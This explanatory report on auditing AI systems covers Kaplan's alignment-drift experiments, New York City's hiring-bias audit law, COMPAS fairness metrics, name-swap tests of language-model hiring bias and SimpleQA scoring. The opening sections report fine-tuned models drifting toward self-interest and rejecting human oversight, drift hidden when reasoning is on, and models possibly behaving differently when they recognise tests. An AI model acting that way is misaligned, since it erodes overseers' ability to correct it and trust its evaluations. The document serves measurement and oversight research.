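Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest, which test whether a model declines money, access or independence that its task does not require. Another 30 test whether it accepts human oversight. A separate model rephrased each question in six ways, giving 180 prompts on each subject. Kaplan also used 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark, without paraphrases. A judge model labelled each answer as aligned or not, counting hedged answers as not aligned. Drift is the change in the percentage of aligned answers.

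Paraphrases keep the result from depending on one wording. But answers to paraphrases of the same question are not independent, so Kaplan calculates the uncertainty by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. Treating every answer as independent would have understated the variance by a factor of up to three.

The first check is a null test, which compares a system with itself. Each version of a model answers every prompt twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers is zero. Across 40 versions and settings, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95 percent interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

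Chen and colleagues had run a simpler null test on GPT-3.5. Between March and June 2023, 27 percent of its answers to an opinion survey changed. When they asked each version the same questions twice, 2.8 percent of the March version's answers changed and 7.0 percent of the June version's did. Random variation therefore explains only a small part of the 27 percent.

A null test shows that a method does not find drift where there is none. To check that the method also finds real drift, Kaplan created drift in known amounts by fine-tuning two models that anyone can download, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. Kaplan varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all and kept the rest of the training the same.

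Kaplan measures drift against the version trained only on correct answers rather than the original model, because any fine-tuning can have side effects. Training on correct medical advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points. Comparing the harmful versions with the original would therefore have overstated the effect of the bad advice.

Kaplan then scored the same answers a second time to find the source of the remaining noise. The judge model contributed only 2 to 16 percent of the variability in the self-interest comparisons, and most of the rest came from randomness in the models' own answers. Adding questions would therefore improve the test more than finding a better judge. A biased judge can still work well, because a bias that affects both versions equally cancels out in the comparison. The judge remains a problem if it can't recognise the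 kind of change that occurred.

### The smallest change a test can detect

A test that finds no drift is informative only if it would probably have found drift that mattered. Kaplan therefore reports the minimum detectable change, the smallest true change that the test would detect 80 percent of the time:

minimum detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

By the usual 5 percent rule, a result has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. If the true change were exactly that large, random variation would push the result below the threshold about half the time. The true change has to be about 2.80 standard errors for an 80 percent chance of detection, and about 3.24 for a 90 percent chance. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the minimum detectable change takes four times as many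 questions.

Kaplan gives these minimum detectable changes, in percentage points, for comparisons that showed little or no drift:

| Model | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama | 8.3 | 7.6 | 20.5 |

With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned answer to about 95 percent of the self-interest prompts, so its answers varied little and small declines were easier to detect. The 35 harmful requests are too few to detect anything but a large change.

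The same rule shows how hard Anthropic's routing error would have been to find with ordinary tests. To compare two separate sets of independent answers, a tester needs about this many in each:

n = 2p(1 − p) × (2.8/Δ)²

Here p is the success rate and Δ is the change. If Claude normally succeeded 80 percent of the time, detecting the fall of 0.16 percentage points in the earlier example would take about 980,000 answers before the fault and the same number after it. Detecting the 3.2-point fall in the worst hour would take about 2,450 answers before and 2,450 after. Testing the misconfigured servers separately would take far fewer, because the assumed fall there was 20 points.

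Rare failures raise the same difficulty. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4 percent from one of 0.9 percent takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version. Some published studies have far fewer independent answers because they draw them all from eight questions.

### Drift that reasoning hides

Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and users can turn this off. Kaplan tested the same fine-tuned versions both ways. The table shows the change in aligned answers to the self-interest prompts, in percentage points:

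| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama (no reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

When 75 percent of the training answers were harmful, Qwen's drift was about 1 point with reasoning on, too small to distinguish from zero with this test, and 30 points with reasoning off. The model also gave harmful answers to 42 percent of new medical questions with reasoning off, compared with 2 percent with it on. Measurements of its internal activity matched the results with reasoning off. On the measure closest to self-interest, the model had moved 71 percent of the way towards the version trained entirely on harmful answers.

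The 30-point figure is less certain than the difference between the two settings. In two later experiments, Kaplan repeated the comparison with reasoning off and found drifts of 21 and 23 points. Readings also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which matters for the result with reasoning on because that comparison used different servers. Both problems are far too small to explain the difference between the settings.

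Letting Qwen reason for up to 256 tokens hid most of the drift. At the 75 percent dose, the measured drift fell from 21 points to 5, even though the reasoning was often cut off. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots also seemed to reduce the drift, from 23 points to 15, but that result is less certain.

Kaplan found little sign of one possible explanation, that Qwen reasoned its way to a selfish position and then concealed it. At the 75 percent dose, only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also give the original safety training a chance to take effect. Kaplan could test whether the lack of reasoning in the training examples matters by adding some, but has not yet done so.

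Companies often shorten or turn off reasoning to save time and money, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default effort. A safety test at one setting may be a poor guide to how a product behaves at another. Overall scores can also hide drift. In a preliminary run with reasoning on, Kaplan found no significant change in the average across seven kinds of behaviour, even though the self-interest score had fallen by about 18 points.

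These results come from two small models, and Kaplan caused the drift on purpose rather than testing an ordinary update by an AI company. Nobody knows whether reasoning hides drift as completely in larger models. The results for most doses rest on a single training run. When Qwen used up its token limit before answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again, which probably concealed some of the drift. The prompts also looked like tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

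Outsiders can apply only part of the method to a commercial chatbot. They can run a null test and calculate the minimum detectable change if they saved the old version's answers before the company replaced it. They usually can't retrain the model with known doses of harmful data, and some products don't let them turn reasoning off.

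## New York City's hiring law: auditing bias with selection rates

Tests for bias compare a system's results across groups of people, and New York City requires one by law. Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has measured how often it favours each sex and racial group. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), New York was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

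### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank, classify or recommend candidates, provided that the employer gives the output enough weight. Under the enforcement agency's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), the output has enough weight if the employer relies on it alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Software that screens résumés at an early stage can be covered even if people make the final choice.

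Coverage therefore depends on both the software and how the employer uses it. A company that buys a résumé scorer needs an audit if it treats the score as its main criterion, but not if the score is one of several equal factors. Each company decides for itself which description fits.

A covered tool needs a new audit every year. The auditor can't have helped develop, sell or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

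### How auditors calculate the impact ratio

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward. The impact ratio is:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool screens 500 men and 400 women:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
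|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 250 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 176 | 44% | 0.88 |

The auditor repeats the calculation for seven racial and ethnic groups, and again for the 14 combinations of those groups with sex.

Some tools only score applicants, and the employer chooses the cut-off. For these, the auditor uses the scoring rate instead of the selection rate. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median of all applicants. If 55 percent of men and 44 percent of women score above the median, the women's impact ratio is 0.80.

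But few employers interview everyone in the top half. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but the 20 highest scorers are 16 men and 4 women. The women's official ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only those 20 people, the women's ratio for interviews is 0.25. Before enforcement began, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that a comparison at the median cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. They work for Holistic AI, which has since become one of the most frequent auditors under the law.

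People usually judge impact ratios by the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 to enforce employment discrimination law. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies will generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main federal enforcer, calls this "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio below four-fifths can prompt an investigation but doesn't settle a case.

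New York adopted the calculation but set no minimum ratio. The department's answers to common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirm that the law requires no particular action after a bad result. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

### What the ratio leaves out

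Small groups make the ratio unstable. In one of the department's illustrations, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. A small group can also distort everyone else's results, because each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate. In another illustration, three of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, as do 12 of 16 Hispanic men, so both groups have the top rate of 75 percent. If the fourth man in the smaller group had also scored above the median, the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75 with no change in their scores.

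Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This removes some of the noise, but as a result many audits report no ratio for Indigenous applicants. The law does not require auditors to test whether chance could explain a gap.

Missing data can matter even more. If another 100 people applied in the first example without stating their sex, the published ratio would still be 0.88. But if all 100 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 176/500, or 35 percent, and their ratio would be 0.70. If the tool selected them all, the women's rate would be 55 percent, higher than the men's.

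In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) calculated bounds like these for the audits that employers and vendors had published by early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios for which they could calculate bounds could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely because it assigns all the applicants with missing data to a single group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28 percent. The city bars auditors from inferring applicants' missing race or sex.

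Pooling records can hide bias even when the data are complete. The department lets auditors combine records from several employers, even if they used the tool to fill different kinds of jobs. Suppose a tool recommends 60 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 40 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants for finance jobs. Each group's pooled rate is 50 percent and the ratio is 1.00, but for finance jobs alone, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.67.

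Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this pattern in real decisions. They obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play computer games. Across all positions combined, the selection rate was 52.5 percent for Black applicants and 58.3 percent for white applicants. The ratio between them was 0.90, well above the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

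The researchers tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. About 11 percent of the 772 positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants. The company had tried to remove bias from each model. More than 60 percent of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups studied, so the true figures could differ, and the researchers expect they are higher.

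The same records show a harm that comparing groups cannot detect, because a set of tools could have perfect impact ratios and still reject the same individuals every time. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none of them, more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected for every position below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

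The ratio also counts only people who applied. The law does not cover software that searches résumé banks or invites people to apply. If an advertising system brings in 900 men and 100 women, and the hiring tool selects half of each, the women's ratio is 1.00 even though men get nine-tenths of the interviews. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the law also does not specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process. The audit might therefore miss a recruiter who rejects most of the women the tool recommends.

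Finally, the ratio does not measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants at random would have a ratio near 1.00 for every large group. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues that under civil rights law any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires, and that regulators should apply this standard to AI. It is unclear whether pymetrics meets that standard. The company trained each model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database, so the scores measure resemblance to those employees, which may not predict good work.

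A low ratio does not prove unfair treatment either, since the groups may differ in relevant experience. Unlike selection rates, experiments that change only an applicant's name can test whether a tool treats equally qualified people differently.

### COMPAS, and why measures of fairness conflict

An auditor could also check how often the tool is wrong about each group. But this would not settle whether the tool is biased, because different ways of counting errors can give opposite answers, as a dispute over criminal-justice software showed.

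In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed records from Broward County, Florida, to test COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a rating meant about the same thing for both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended.

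Both sets of figures were correct. ProPublica had compared false positive rates, the share of people who did not reoffend whom the score wrongly flagged. Northpointe had compared predictive value, the share of flagged people who did reoffend. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why the two disagreed. In any group,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

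Here p is the base rate (the share of the group that reoffends), v is the predictive value and m is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. If two groups have the same v and m but different p, their false positive rates must differ. In Broward County the base rate was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

The same arithmetic applies to hiring. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants from group A would do a job well, but only 20 of 100 from group B would, perhaps because the employer advertised the job where experienced members of group A would see it. Here, a false positive is an unsuitable applicant whom the tool recommends.

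| | Group A | Group B, equal predictive value | Group B, equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Suitable and recommended | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| Unsuitable but recommended | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Recommendations that are right | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Suitable applicants missed | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Unsuitable applicants recommended | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

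In the middle column, a recommendation is equally likely to be right for both groups, but an unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to be recommended as one from group B. In the last column, the error rates are the same for both groups, but only half of the recommendations for group B are right. Neither version satisfies the four-fifths rule, and even a tool that made no mistakes would fail it, with a ratio of 0.40. To reach a ratio of 0.80, the tool would have to recommend 40 people from group B, at least 20 of them unsuitable.

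In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores that express a probability. A given score cannot correspond to the same probability in every group while people with the same outcome also receive the same average score in every group. As in Chouldechova's result, the exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction.

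Someone therefore has to decide which errors matter most, and the people affected will often disagree. An employer may care most whether recommendations are right, while a suitable applicant cares about the chance of being missed. People can also dispute the base rates. Records of reoffending depend on whom the police arrest, and records of job performance depend on managers' ratings, so a bias in either would carry over into every measure in the table except the impact ratio.

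### How employers and the city have applied the law

About five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators working with Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to job seekers from 13.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use a covered tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might also have sent notices by email, or posted its audit somewhere hard to find. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell a breach from a lawful absence. Because they didn't know how many employers had to comply, they couldn't calculate what share of them did.

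Some employers may have run an audit and decided not to publish it. A single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Consumer Reports' *New Research* says the researchers suspected that employers were more likely to post favourable audits than unfavourable ones. If so, the published ratios would make hiring tools in general look fairer than they are.

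Low ratios can seem rare or common, depending on whether one counts individual ratios or whole audits. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 percent of the ratios exceeded 0.8. In the larger collection, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits. The two findings are compatible because a full audit contains 23 ratios, of which at least three are 1.00 by definition. If each of the other 20 had an independent 4 percent chance of falling below 0.8, about 56 percent of audits would include at least one ratio below 0.8.

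In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the main findings. The city department that enforces the law had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and identified at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75 percent of them never reached the department. The very small number of complaints the department received is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

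The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. It has also gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November 17 alert from the law firm WilmerHale. The firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities, along with pricing and subscriptions, and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. The city has ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026*.

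Other governments have taken different approaches. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes a Connecticut law, effective from October 2027, that draws on New York's but requires notices instead of bias audits. Courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when judging discrimination claims. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited uses of AI in employment that have discriminatory effects. In a 2025 executive order, President Trump attacked the federal doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. The four-fifths rule is based on that doctrine.

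### Disclosure or false reassurance

The impact ratio is useful because employers can calculate it now. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) notes that it doesn't require a record of which applicants would have been good hires, which employers rarely have for the people they rejected. It is also simple enough for outsiders to check, which they can do because the law requires audit results to be published. Gerchick and colleagues found that 54 percent of audits contained a ratio above 1, which the city's definition rules out. This generally happened because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when choosing the comparison group.

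Critics reply that companies present the audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. The law also lets auditors use test data when real data are too scarce, and they did so in 16 percent of the reports. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such an audit would tend to produce good ratios whatever the tool did, and it does not show how the tool treats real applicants.

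Some auditors share the concern. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024) adds checks on how a company governs its tool and assesses its risks, and treats them as prerequisites for calculating the ratio rigorously. Companies have to do more under this framework, but the audit also includes judgements that outsiders can't verify as easily as they can check a division.

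The argument for disclosure is sound in principle, but it holds only if employers have to disclose, and so far they have largely been able to choose whether to do so. Much of the problem could be fixed while still reporting a simple number. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register their audits with the city before using a tool, and that auditors report bounds for missing data and results at the cut-offs employers actually use. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a separate ratio for each position. An employer that also wanted to know whether its tool picks good workers would have to track how the people it hired perform, and ideally hire a few whom the tool had rejected.

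## Swapping names on job applications to test language models for bias

A name-swap test can show whether a hiring tool treats equally qualified people differently, which selection rates cannot show. The tester gives a language model two copies of an application that differ only in the name and compares the decisions. If the model regularly accepts applications from Greg Baker and rejects otherwise identical ones from Jamal Jones, the name must be the reason.

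The design comes from experiments on human employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They used birth certificates to find distinctively white and African-American names, checked with people in Chicago that the names suggested the intended race, and assigned them to résumés at random. Résumés with white names got about one callback for every 10 sent, compared with about one for every 15 with African-American names. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) describes a later experiment on large American companies that measured whether employers tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

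An employer would probably notice the same résumé under two names, so these researchers sent different résumés and relied on random assignment to make the groups comparable. A language model normally keeps no memory between requests, so a tester can give it the same application under both names.

### Counting the pairs that differ

Suppose a tester gives two models 1,000 pairs of applications each, with a white name on one copy and a Black name on the other:

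| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both copies | 600 | 500 |
| Rejects both copies | 340 | 260 |
| Accepts only the white name (b) | 40 | 130 |
| Accepts only the Black name (c) | 20 | 110 |
| Gap in acceptance rates | 2 points | 2 points |
| Test statistic | 6.0 | 1.5 |

Pairs in which both copies get the same decision give no information about which name the model prefers, so the test uses only the others. If the model leaned neither way, each of those pairs would be like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

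χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. Model A passes that threshold, so its preference for white names is probably real. Model B has the same gap, but chance could easily explain it. Model B may still be the worse tool, since a new name changes its decision in almost a quarter of cases. Swapping one white name for another would show how much of that instability is sensitivity to any change.

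Pairing also requires much less data. If the decisions differ in 5.8 percent of pairs, a tester needs about 4,500 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 1 percentage point. With separate groups and an acceptance rate of 50 percent, the tester would need about 39,000 applicants in each group.

### Studies that disagree

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found strong bias against Black applicants in three models that are now old. These models convert each text into a list of numbers and rank résumés by how closely their numbers match those of a job description. The researchers put names on 554 public résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and checked which names reached the top 10 percent. The models significantly favoured white names in 85.1 percent of tests and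 Black names in 8.6 percent. They favoured white men over Black men in every test that compared the two.

Those percentages show how often the models favoured a group, but not by how much. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data using a form of impact ratio for white and Black men among one model's top 50 candidates. The ratio averaged 0.763 and was below 0.8 in 55 percent of cases. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the formula always divides the lower selection rate by the higher one. If coin tosses decided which group filled each of the 50 places, the ratio would still average about 0.81 and fall below 0.8 in 48 percent of cases.

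Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found bias in the other direction, but only under some conditions. They tested general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and told them not to discriminate. In a simple test based on earlier research, the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and culture description, taken from its public careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, those three models chose to interview Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same résumé. The gap for a smaller model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. The models also favoured women over men, generally by less.

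Part of the disagreement may come from the age of the models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each was given 24,024 pairs of applications for entry-level jobs and had to decide whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, accepted only the application with the white name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points (test statistic about 186).

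None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. One of them, GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no clear gap between men and women either. The finding that newer models don't favour white names is solid for this task, but the claim that the bias reversed between generations is less secure because it depends on one old model.

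Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found almost no effect of names in five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They chose their main test before collecting any data. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models accepted applications with Black names 0.2 percentage points less often than those with white names, with a 95 percent interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. Across hiring, lending and medical triage, none of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. At least for these prompts, the interval rules out an average gap as large as most of those that Gao and colleagues found. However, the hiring test swapped names on only 12 different applications, so it covers far fewer kinds of candidate and job than their study did.

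Results from India also conflict. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one study in which models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often, and another that swapped names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect of gender, caste or region.

### What a name conveys besides race

In Wilson and Caliskan's main test, the white names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in a large collection of text, roughly in line with the American population. When the researchers used white names that were as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, and the models favoured Black names in 51.9 percent of tests and white names in 22.2 percent.

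The main test is closer to what Black applicants would face, because a model that marks down rare names would hurt them in practice. The version with equally common names comes closer to isolating race, but its white names include Ethel, Mildred and Wilbert, which suggest an older applicant. The frequency counts are also unreliable, since the count for May includes the month and the count for Virginia includes the state.

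Names can signal social class too. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this by comparing callbacks for each name with the average education of mothers who chose it, and found little relationship. They studied employers in two American cities, so the result would need to be checked again for a language model.

### Rankings, order and pay

Ranking applications can reveal a preference that rarely changes yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a model scores applications out of 100, adds half a point for a white-sounding name and accepts everyone who scores at least 60. The name will change the decision only for applicants who would otherwise miss the pass mark by half a point or less. But if the model ranks two applications that are identical except for the name, it will always put the one with the white-sounding name first.

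When a model ranks applications, it may favour whichever comes first. Suppose a model choosing between identical applications from Emily and Lakisha picks Emily 65 percent of the time when she comes first and 45 percent when she comes second. A tester who always listed Emily first would greatly overstate the preference for her name. Averaging the two orders gives 55 percent, so her name adds 5 percentage points to an even split, and coming first adds another 10.

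Testing each pair of applications in both orders corrects for the effect of order only if the name still has some influence on the model's choice. A model that always picked the first application would pick each name exactly 50 percent of the time, even if it would strongly prefer one name without the order effect.

Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications at a time. When the prompt allowed ties and the applications differed only in the names, the models tied them every time, which revealed nothing about their preferences. The researchers therefore used applications of different quality and arranged them so each racial group appeared equally often in each position and at each level of quality. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average. This was about twice the largest effect of any group's names, although the difference between the two effects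 was within the margin of error.

A model can also favour one group in hiring and another in pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, but recommended paying them less. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) tested five mostly older models on 2,484 résumés and also found a pay gap, with salary estimates averaging 1 to 3 percent higher for the male versions than for the female ones.

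The male versions also used words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic", so that test changed more than the name. In a smaller test with otherwise identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when they were told to act as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of the four when they were told to act as senior experts. An employer that tested only interview decisions would miss any gap in these estimates.

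### Context and training

Karvonen and Marks could not find a simple rule for which prompts produced bias. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap caused by Meta's details, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language from Meta's careers page caused the gap, but deleting it from the prompt made little difference.

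Vohra and Ravikiran, by contrast, found that rewording their short instructions had no clear effect. Their first analysis seemed to show that one new wording lowered the ratings of Black applicants by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, but the applications given Black names were weaker. When they compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect disappeared.

Training may explain why the more recent bias tends to favour Black and female candidates. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on candidates for 177 occupations, and stated each candidate's group instead of signalling it with a name. Models trained to follow instructions and human preferences selected Black candidates 8 percent more often than otherwise identical white candidates and women 13 percent more often than men, but disabled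 candidates 6 percent less often than non-disabled candidates.

The researchers also compared ten of these models with earlier versions that had not had this training. The training had made the advantages for Black and female candidates about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large. Training meant to make models behave well can therefore increase their existing biases.

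A model may also learn to look fair only on familiar tests. That would fit the near-zero gaps Karvonen and Marks found with simple prompts, and models often recognise such tests. But none of these studies shows that a developer trained a model to pass the tests, and unfamiliar details could change a model's decisions for other reasons.

### From the test to a real hiring system

Employers who use a language model to screen applicants add job requirements and their own instructions, may filter out some applicants before using the model, and often leave the final choice to a person. Researchers often present name-swap results as evidence of discrimination in hiring even when they tested a bare model with a one-paragraph prompt. Karvonen and Marks used more realistic prompts, but these typically had no detailed job description either.

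Human review does not reliably correct bias in AI recommendations. In an experiment described by the University of Washington (2025), 528 people chose job candidates to interview, with or without simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, they picked equally qualified white and non-white men at equal rates. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them about 90 percent of the time. The participants were online volunteers with no real job to fill, so professional recruiters might behave differently.

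Defenders of name-swap tests reply that an effect caused by the name alone is informative wherever it appears. An employer can attribute a low impact ratio to differences in experience, but not when the applications are identical except for the name. The test can also detect bias that the model's explanations do not reveal. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's apparent race or sex had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and found that the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

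The defenders are right that a consistent effect proves a model can discriminate, but it does not show how much the model will discriminate in another system, or against whom. Mistral Small's gap was 2 points with one prompt and 11 with another, and neither figure predicts the gap with a particular employer's prompt. A result of no bias is even harder to generalise, because it covers only the clues that the tester changed. Karvonen and Marks found that models also favoured candidates who listed a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, over those who listed Georgetown or Emory.

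Employers could avoid most of this uncertainty by running the test on their own systems. They could copy past applications, change the names and put both versions through the filters, instructions and model they use for real candidates. They would not need to know any applicant's race or sex, so the missing data that weakens New York's audits would not matter. To include the human decision, they would have to send the two versions to different reviewers, because anyone who saw both would recognise the test.

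## Fact questions: counting wrong answers and admissions of ignorance

Measuring how often a chatbot states falsehoods requires a list of correct answers, unlike a name-swap test, which only compares a model's decisions with each other. The simplest tests of this kind ask short factual questions, give the model no documents or search tools, and compare its replies with the list. The model can also abstain by declining to answer or saying that it doesn't know, and how a test scores abstentions can determine which model ranks highest.

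### SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Paid trainers wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time, and kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's models was wrong. A second trainer then answered each question independently, and the researchers dropped any question on which the two disagreed.

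A judge model marked each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 |

GPT-4o knew more answers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also gave far more wrong ones. The F-score tries to reflect both facts. It is the harmonic mean of two shares, the correct answers out of all questions and the correct answers out of those attempted, and it simplifies to:

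F = 2 × correct / (questions + attempts)

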